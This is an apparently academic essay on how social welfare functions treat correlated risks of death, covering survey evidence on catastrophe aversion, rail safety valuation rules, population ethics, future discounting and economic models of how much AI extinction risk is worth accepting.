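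In another question, described in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* (Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen, 2023), most of Keller and Sarin's subjects would rather give each of ten rescuers a 10% risk of death than have one rescuer die for certain. Attema and his co-authors attribute this choice to a dislike of unequal chances, although it looks like the same preference for taking risks together. Their explanation makes sense only if the question has already singled out the rescuer who will die.

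Later evidence on health points the other way. Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2020) interviewed a representative sample of the Spanish population face to face. According to Attema and colleagues, the respondents minded uncertainty about the group's total health more than unequal outcomes, while the reverse was true for income.

In their own experiment, Attema and colleagues asked university students to judge as impartial spectators. In one question, two groups of people each have an even chance of living for 30 or 40 years. The students chose between a policy that always gives both groups the same lifespan and one that always gives them different lifespans. If anything, they leaned towards different lifespans, but the evidence for this was much weaker than the evidence that they disliked unequal chances. This result is stronger evidence against some egalitarian views than others. The two-group Gini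 rule rates the same-lifespan policy as better by 2.5 years per person, while the square-root EDE rates it as better by less than a fifth of a year, which a student could easily ignore.

Experiments with real money are no clearer. Rheinberger and Treich cite one in which people would pay more to insure against independent losses than against losses they would share with others, which suggests that they prefer to lose together. In another, people preferred their chances of a gain to be independent of other people's. Participants had their own money at stake, so they may have cared about correlation because it affected how they would compare with their peers, a reason that an impartial planner does not have.

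### When only the total stays the same

Keller and Sarin's most lopsided result comes from a question about 100 islanders who need a scarce serum. If everyone gets the same small dose, each has an independent 10% chance of dying. If the 50 northerners get all the serum, their risk falls to 5%, while the 50 southerners stay at 15%. Ten people die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 subjects chose equal doses.

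Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion because equal doses make the death toll more spread out. But the variance rises only from 8.75 to 9, and people are much more likely to have chosen equal doses because the alternative leaves the southerners with nothing. Their choice is good evidence that they care about risk equity, but almost no evidence about whether they want deaths to occur together.

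Keller and Sarin also asked which options were fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. In *Chinese and Americans agree on what is fair*, Bian and Keller (1999) compared the answers of Chinese students and junior professionals with those of Keller and Sarin's American respondents. The two nationalities had similar views about fairness, but the Chinese respondents' choices didn't follow those views. The middle-aged professionals' choices differed more from the Americans' than the young management students' did. Asking people which policy is fairer therefore can't replace asking them which is better.

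The most detailed evidence on clustering comes from British railways. After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how it should value safety. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, report a survey in which people met in 30 small groups but answered individually. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, give the full answers. Of 222 people, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed.

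Rheinberger and Treich say the 67% think that separate accidents are worse. But people who think the two are equally bad should also disagree with the statement. Another question in the survey distinguishes these opinions by describing two safety schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one by preventing large accidents and the other small ones.

| Preference | Share of 222 people |
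|---|---|
| Prevent deaths in small accidents | 46% |
| Both schemes equally good | 31% |
| Prevent deaths in large accidents | 23% |

Nearly a third gave the answer that utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism would give if the victims are alike, and twice as many people put small accidents first as put large ones first. Some put small accidents first because they doubted that spending could do much to prevent large ones, whose causes are unique and hard to predict. Anyone who thought this wasn't comparing equal numbers of prevented deaths, even though the question specified them. The question also doesn't state each passenger's risk, though it gives no reason to think that the schemes protect different people.

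Recent disasters seem to change these opinions little. In a 1998 study of 130 people in England and Wales, 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. In a new sample of 150 people from the London commuter area, the figure was 23%.

### How much more, if anything?

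Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, tried to measure the strength of people's preferences. They surveyed 1,033 people at home and 1,957 online. Each question started with two programmes that would each prevent ten deaths. They then changed the number of deaths one programme would prevent until the respondent thought the two equally good. On average, preventing a death in a large collision counted 1.18 times as much as preventing one in a single-fatality accident, and preventing a death in a large tunnel fire counted 1.11 times as much. They found no statistically significant premium for multiple-fatality accidents.

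These averages depend on a disputed method. Jones-Lee and Spackman explain the problem with an example, adapted here to accidents. Suppose half of a group count a death in a large accident as twice as bad as one in a small accident, and the other half count it as half as bad. The average of 2 and 1/2 is 1.25, which looks like a premium for large accidents. But if we divide the value of a death in a small accident by that of one in a large accident, the average is also 1.25, which looks like a premium for small accidents. To avoid this, the researchers gave each person's more important kind of death a value of 1 and the other kind a fraction, then compared the average values of the two kinds. In the example, this gives both kinds equal weight.

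In *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* (2014), the engineer Philip Thomas objects that this index is biased against people who want more spent on large accidents, and recommends the ordinary average instead. The index does limit the effect of strong opinions. If one person in ten counts deaths in large accidents 100 times as much and the rest see no difference, the ordinary average is 10.9, while the index is only 1.11. But the index equally limits strong opinions in favour of spending more on small accidents, and the ordinary average has the defect that Jones-Lee and Spackman describe. The Underground survey shows no premium for large accidents by either method, with an ordinary average of 0.98 and an index of 0.79. Thomas's objection matters more for the later surveys, where an ordinary average might have shown a larger premium.

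In one experiment in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) asked people to choose between road safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people each one killed. He modelled the badness of an accident as the number of deaths raised to some power. A power of 1 makes every death count equally, and a higher one expresses catastrophe aversion. He estimated a power of 0.84, which makes an accident that kills six people about 4.5 times as bad as one that kills one person. When he asked people about their answers afterwards, they said that the authorities should be accountable for many small accidents, but saw rare large ones as random. This suggests that some of them were assigning blame rather than judging how bad the accidents were.

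### Reading the overall balance

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys about lives. They classify 13 as favouring the more spread-out death toll, three as favouring the less spread-out one and three as mixed. These results clearly count against catastrophe aversion, but they don't show that most people prefer a common fate, because the 13 include the serum question, where the choice was really about who got the serum, and the Underground survey, where many people saw no difference.

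Two studies besides the survey by Hammerton and his co-authors found catastrophe aversion. One surveyed 22 senior French officials, who may have been thinking about their own responsibility for local safety. The other asked about accidents at nuclear power stations. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread explains why this result differs from Rheinberger's on road accidents, since people have little control over a nuclear accident but drive every day. If so, the type of hazard may matter to people more than the number of deaths.

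The best-known question in the review comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while another has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. If chance decides which 200 people survive, everyone has a 2/3 chance of death under either programme, so the programmes differ only in how correlated the deaths are. The majority preference depended on the wording. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when it described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version by James Druckman that mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

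Some proposed explanations for preferring a more spread-out toll would morally support that preference, and others would undermine it. People who dislike "dooming" particular individuals, as Rheinberger and Treich put it, may have a considered objection to outcomes in which some die while others live, which is the egalitarian case for the lifeboat. "Psychophysical numbing" is a failure to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. Someone who reacts to 1,000 deaths much as they would to 500 will treat one huge disaster as less bad than many small ones, without having judged that the additional victims matter less.

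Other influences are harder to interpret. Olivola and Sagara (2009) found that showing people different patterns of death tolls beforehand changed their answers to the disease question. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which should make rare disasters seem worse. Most of the surveys found no such effect, and Rheinberger and Treich think this is more likely because other psychological factors outweigh the tendency than because the tendency is absent.

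### Official rules that penalise large accidents

Many government agencies give extra weight to accidents that could kill a lot of people, on the grounds that society is especially averse to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stated in 1975 that the public seemed more willing to accept many small accidents than rarer, more severe ones with a smaller total impact. Rheinberger objects that there was no evidence that ordinary people wanted the extra weight.

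Regulators in several European countries use a line on a graph to set the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Both axes are logarithmic, and a line that falls with a slope steeper than 1 expresses catastrophe aversion. Suppose the line allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100 years. A slope of 1 would allow accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, while a slope of 2 would allow them only once in 10,000 years. Regulators using the steeper line would reject a factory that kills 100 people once in 9,000 years and accept one that kills ten people once in 101 years, although the second has about nine times as many expected deaths.

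British Rail's rule was simpler. From 1994 it used two figures for the value of preventing a death. The standard one was £715,330, the same as for roads. The higher one, £2 million (2.8 times as much), applied to risks that affected many people who had little or no control over them, and to cases where the risk was already high. A £15 million scheme expected to prevent ten deaths would pass a cost-benefit test at the higher figure, which puts the benefit at £20 million, but fail at the standard one, which puts it at about £7 million. The multiplier came from expert judgement and covered six factors, including dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe, so only part of it was a penalty for large accidents. In 2003 the industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board dropped the higher figure, partly because of the survey evidence.

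Public alarm after a disaster may have misled officials about what people want. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in a computer game. In one village, disasters were rare but hit 90% of the houses. In another, they were ten times as common but hit only 9%, so each house faced the same risk in both. When a safe village offered the same average payoff, students chose the village with rare, large disasters 30% of the time and the one with frequent, small disasters 29% of the time. When disasters caused larger losses, the shares were 23% and 25%. But students were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one. Together, these results show that a strong reaction to a large disaster needn't reflect an earlier preference for avoiding one. They don't show how people value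 other people's lives, because the neighbouring houses were only squares on a map and the students risked only their own points and a small cash bonus.

### From answers to functions

If a regulator justifies a penalty for large accidents by saying that the public wants it, surveys can show that claim is wrong, and for British railways they largely have. But a regulator could instead argue that large accidents are worse, whatever the public thinks. A majority against that view is a reason to re-examine the argument, but doesn't refute it. The disease question shows the risk of relying on majorities, because no function that depends only on who lives and who dies could agree with both majorities.

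Even a stable preference for common fates would fit several functions. Someone who chose to rescue the miners together might accept expected EDE prioritarianism or the ex post Gini rule. Or they might be a utilitarian who was thinking about the survivors' grief, or about how the rescuers would feel if they left half the miners behind.

A better survey would rule out bereavement, give everyone equal chances, describe each option by both its deaths and its survivors, and ask for a number instead of a choice. In the boat case, it could ask how high the lifeboat's chance of sinking would have to be before the draw was better. The answer would help tell the views apart, since it is 43% under catastrophe-averse utilitarianism, for example, but 75% under the ex post Gini rule.

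## What changes if a shared disaster would also prevent future lives?

In every example so far, the same people have existed whatever happened. But a disaster that killed everyone would also prevent later generations from existing, so the correlation between people's risks can affect how many people ever live. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan are all that will be left of humanity once the skipper drowns, and 96 people will live later if at least one of the four survives. (We have to ignore the question of how a lone survivor would have children.)

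The draw always leaves two survivors, so all 96 later people will live. On the rafts, there is a 1/16 chance that nobody survives, so the expected number of later lives is 90. On the lifeboat, the expected number is 48. Each passenger still has a 50% chance of dying under all three policies.

Total utilitarianism extends the utilitarian sum to cases like this. As Adler describes it, we take each person who ever exists, subtract from their well-being the level that is exactly as good as never existing, and add up the results. Suppose that level is 0 and every later person has a well-being of 81. The passengers still contribute an expected 212 under each policy, but the later people add 7,776 under the draw, 7,290 on the rafts and 3,888 on the lifeboat, so the three policies are no longer tied.

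### Possible people have prospects too

Total utilitarianism still ignores correlation as such. Adler extends Decomposability to cases like this by treating non-existence as a possible result in a person's prospect. Two policies are then equally good if each person who might exist has the same chance of existing, and the same chances of each level of well-being, under both. The draw and the lifeboat don't meet this condition, because a later person is certain to exist under the draw but has only an even chance of existing under the lifeboat.

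We can make the prospects match by adding a coin toss to the draw. After the two winners row away, the toss decides whether they reach land where they can raise children. Each passenger still has an even chance of death, and each later person now has an even chance of existing. Total utilitarianism gives this policy a score of 4,100, the same as the lifeboat's, although exactly two passengers die under the draw and either none or all four die under the lifeboat policy.

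The tie also returns if the later population is proportional to the number of survivors. If each survivor would have 24 descendants, the expected number of later lives is 48 under all three policies. Common fate is worse in the original case only because a single survivor is enough to restore the whole population.

A regulator therefore needs to know how the passengers' risks are correlated to work out the later people's prospects, just as the analyst did when some passengers would grieve for others. Here the only extra figure needed is the chance that everyone dies. With the coin tosses that always produce an even number of deaths, that chance is 1/8, so the expected number of later lives falls to 84, even though the risks of any two passengers are uncorrelated.

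If we look only at the number of passengers who die, this total utilitarian seems catastrophe-averse, because the first three deaths each lower the total by 56, while the fourth lowers it by 7,832. The total utilitarian therefore prefers the draw unless the lifeboat's chance of sinking is below 1.4%. If that chance were 2%, the total utilitarian would expose each passenger to a 50% risk of death instead of a 2% risk, for the sake of people who might never exist.

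### Other ways to count possible people

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a critical level from each person's well-being. This level is higher than the well-being of a life that is as good as never existing, and adding a person makes the outcome better only if their well-being is above it. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. The table uses a critical level of 60 and, for now, leaves everyone who lived before the four passengers out of the average. Its last column gives the chance of sinking at which the lifeboat would be as good as the draw.

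| | Draw | Rafts | Lifeboat | Break-even chance of sinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 7,988 | 7,502 | 4,100 | 1.4% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | 1,988 | 1,862 | 980 | 5% |
| Average utilitarianism | 79.9 | 76.5 | 53 | 2% |
| Utilitarian sum for the passengers only | 212 | 212 | 212 | 50% |

The critical level determines whether adding the later people is good or bad, and by how much. At a critical level of 81 the three policies tie, and at 90 the lifeboat ranks first because it is the most likely to prevent 96 lives that are bad additions on this view. That may seem absurd when those lives are as good as the survivors'. But a critical level also avoids the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. Adler doesn't choose between the total and critical-level views. Both satisfy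 the extended version of Decomposability, as do their ex post prioritarian counterparts, which transform each person's well-being and the level subtracted from it, then sum the differences.

Average utilitarianism doesn't satisfy it. Suppose Ann has an even chance of a well-being of 81 or 25, and Zoe has an even chance of existing with a well-being of 53. If Zoe exists only when Ann does well, the average is 67 or 25, so its expected value is 46. If Zoe exists only when Ann does badly, the average is 81 or 39, so its expected value is 60. Ann and Zoe each have the same prospects in both cases. So a view that ignores correlation in a fixed population can become sensitive to it when the number of people varies.

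Adler objects to the average view because people whom a choice doesn't affect can change which option is better. In one of his examples, adding Antonio at 30 raises the average if the other two people are at 40 and 10, but lowers it if they are at 100 and 60. A regulator using the average view could ignore past generations when assessing policies that don't change who will live, but would have to estimate how well those generations lived if a policy might change the number of future people. Adler finds this discontinuity jarring. Among extensions of utilitarianism that meet some mild conditions, only those that subtract a constant from each person's well-being and add up the results avoid it.

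Counting past people also makes the average view behave much more like a sum. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers how much well-being the present generation should give up to prevent a catastrophe that would rule out later people. If the background population is much larger than the present generation, the average view gives nearly the same answer as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. In the boat example, including 100,000 past people with an average well-being of 60 raises the lifeboat's break-even chance of sinking from 2% to about 5%, the same as in the table's critical-level row. Zoe's effect also nearly disappears. Including a thousand past people at 50 reduces the extra well-being Ann would need to make up for Zoe existing at the wrong time from about 19 units to about 0.03.

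Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On a common version, never existing isn't bad for anyone, so the loss of the 96 later people gives us no reason to prefer the draw. The ranking then depends on how we evaluate the passengers' prospects. A utilitarian who counts only the passengers is indifferent, while someone who accepts expected EDE prioritarianism ranks the lifeboat first, despite its 50% chance of ending humanity.

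Another version counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. If the skipper can only hold the draw or give the seats to Ann and Bob, the 96 later people will exist either way, so their well-being counts. But if he could also use the lifeboat, their existence would depend on his choice, so their well-being would no longer count. It is hard to see why having this extra option should make their well-being stop mattering.

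### Is catastrophe aversion really about the future?

As part of his defence of Pareto for equal risk, Fleurbaey suspects that people dread shared disasters mainly because later generations would never exist. This worry can't arise in his own model, because its population is fixed and already includes any future generations that matter.

The boat example supports part of his suggestion. Total utilitarianism gives no weight to whether people die together, yet it ranks the draw far above the alternative once later lives are at stake. Someone who also strongly prefers the draw may therefore be counting those later lives without realising it.

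Evolution may also have linked the two concerns. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite the economist Arthur Robson's argument that, from an evolutionary point of view, a risk people face separately is better than an equally large risk they all share. Survivors of separate risks can have more children, but nobody is left to do so if everyone dies. People might then fear shared risks even when no future generation is in danger. This would explain the fear but wouldn't show that shared deaths are worse in those cases.

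But Fleurbaey's suggestion can't explain all catastrophe aversion. Most people in the survey by Hammerton and his co-authors preferred one certain death to independent risks, and humanity would have continued either way. It also can't explain official rules that penalise one accident with 100 deaths more than ten accidents with ten deaths each. It does fit the finding that most people don't want extra spending on large railway accidents, which don't threaten later generations.

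We could test the suggestion by adding a settlement elsewhere whose members will have the same 96 descendants whatever happens on the boat. Total utilitarianism then ranks the three policies equally again. Anyone who still prefers the draw must have a reason other than the loss of later lives.

### How aversion to shared risks can discount the future

Even if we count every possible person, we can still be averse to shared risks. In *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, Bommier and Zuber (2008) apply this aversion to the number of generations that ever live. They use it to explain why a planner who treats all generations equally might still discount the future, that is, give less weight to later benefits.

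An older explanation is that the world might end before those benefits arrive. But this would justify the discount rates governments typically use, 1% to 5% a year, only if the chance of the world ending each year were just as high. At 5% a year, the world would be more likely than not to end within 14 years. Bommier and Zuber wanted an explanation that didn't require such a high risk.

They treat each generation as one person, who either lives at some standard of living or never exists. The planner ranks policies by the expected value of a social utility function U, and the ranking must meet three conditions:

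- If generations face independent risks, a policy is better if it gives at least one of them higher expected utility and none of them less.
- The well-being of generations that have already died doesn't affect the ranking of policies for later ones.
- If there is no uncertainty, it doesn't matter which generation has which standard of living.

The first condition is a restricted version of the Pareto condition, because it doesn't apply when generations' risks are correlated. Writing uₜ for the utility of generation t, with 0 for a generation that never exists, the three conditions lead to

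U = (1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)(1 − εu₃)…],

or to the plain sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …, which is what the formula approaches as ε gets close to zero. The constant ε expresses the planner's attitude to shared risks, and εuₜ must always be less than 1. With an unrestricted Pareto condition, only the plain sum would be possible.

For two generations, the formula becomes

U = u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂.

If the two generations' risks are independent, the expected product of their utilities equals the product of their expected utilities. The planner's ranking of prospects then depends only on each generation's expected utility, and raising either one always makes a prospect better. If the risks are correlated, the ranking also depends on the correlation. Suppose each generation has an even chance of existing with a utility of 1, and ε is 0.2. The expected value of U is 1 if exactly one generation will exist,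 0.95 if their chances are independent, and 0.9 if either both or neither will exist.

A positive ε means that the planner is averse to catastrophes, in the sense of preferring a less uncertain number of generations when the expected number is the same. Bommier and Zuber acknowledge their editor's point that this planner would rather give up the last generation for certain than face an even chance of losing both or neither of the last two. Fleurbaey's suggestion doesn't support that preference, because the expected number of future lives is the same either way.

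To see where the discounting comes from, suppose the world has a probability p of ending in each period. The tenth generation can exist only if the first nine have, so their chances of existing are strongly correlated. With a positive ε, each earlier generation reduces the value of adding a later one. If every generation that lives has utility u, the weight on each generation falls from one period to the next by

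ρ = p + (1 − p)εu.

If p is 0.1% and εu is 2%, the discount rate ρ is about 2.1%. A benefit 100 periods away has about 12% of the weight of the same benefit now, compared with 90% if we discount only for the chance that the world ends. The worst case for the planner is that only a few generations ever live, and they make sacrifices for descendants who never exist.

The planner would give every generation the same weight if they knew exactly how many there would be and all had the same standard of living, so the discounting doesn't come from favouring the present. The discount rate stays close to 2% even if p is extremely small. Bommier and Zuber explain that a lower p makes the end of the world less likely in any period, but also increases the number of generations we should expect, and so the loss if the world does end.

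In this model, aversion to catastrophes makes it less valuable to prevent human extinction. With a positive ε, the value of all future generations together can't exceed 1/ε, however many there are. Suppose every generation has a utility of 1 and a policy could permanently halve the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05% per period. The policy would be worth about 1,000 times the first generation's utility under the plain sum, but only about 1.2 times that utility with ε at 0.02.

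A negative ε instead expresses a preference for generations to share the same fate, and makes the discount rate lower than the chance of the world ending. But if that chance is low enough, the expected value of U can be infinite, so the formula can't rank policies. Bommier and Zuber don't take a position on which sign is right. They show what follows from an aversion to shared risks, but someone who wants to discount the future for this reason still has to defend that aversion.

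### Extinction caused by AI

A few economists have used social welfare functions to evaluate the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk is worth taking if AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. His planner calculates the expected sum of discounted utility for everyone alive at each time. Under one common assumption about how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, the planner should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%, or up to 29% if AI would also halve the ordinary death rate.

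Jones points out that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. The model includes future people, but they don't change this result because births are proportional to the number of people alive. Losing a tenth of the population therefore also means losing a tenth of everyone who would have lived later. This is like the version of the boat example in which each survivor has 24 descendants. If the population could recover from losing a tenth of its members, a 10% chance of extinction would be worse.

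He adds that many people would treat the two risks differently, which could justify accepting less extinction risk. Whether it does depends on their reasons. If we leave later people aside and use the well-being figures from the boat example, a 7.9% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population under catastrophe-averse utilitarianism with the square root of total well-being. Under expected EDE prioritarianism, the figure is 12.6%, because if everyone dies, there is no inequality between victims and survivors. An egalitarian concern about shared fates could therefore justify accepting more extinction risk.

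*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models extinction as a risk of death for each living person, as economists did with Covid-19. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. The paper's baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years and that spending could eliminate half of it, which gives an optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP a year. This calculation includes only people who are already alive, so an equally preventable hazard that gave everyone an independent 1% risk would justify the same spending. If it also includes a future generation as large as the present one, the budget rises to 29.5%. The increase depends on the deaths being shared, because if the risks were independent, most people would survive and could still have children.

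Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. A government can accept this argument without deciding how much possible people matter. But standard cost-benefit analysis ignores correlation, so it gives no reason to prioritize preventing extinction over preventing separate deaths when the risk to each person is the same.

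Growiec and Prettner compare how much extinction risk and individual mortality risk reduce the value of future consumption. Let M be the annual chance of extinction and m a person's annual chance of dying from other causes. For a selfish person, the value of future consumption is multiplied by (1 − M)(1 − m) each year, so it makes no difference which risk is 1% and which is 0.1%. For a planner who adds up everyone's utility in a population of constant size, the long-run factor is 1 − M, because births replace those who die from other causes. This planner would discount the future by 1% a year if the larger risk were extinction, but by 0.1% if it were individual death.

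Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much extinction risk a planner should accept for faster growth. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and fairly high risk aversion, the limit is about 0.28%. (The text has 0.0028%, but the results table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) They acknowledge that they model extinction like an individual's risk of death, and that humanity may be less willing to accept it. They suggest that any extra weight on extinction would add to the discount rate. But a higher discount rate is a poor substitute for an aversion to shared deaths, which should lower the acceptable risk. In their results, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers the acceptable risk from 69% to 45% when risk aversion is lower, but raises it from 0.22% to 0.28% when risk aversion is higher.
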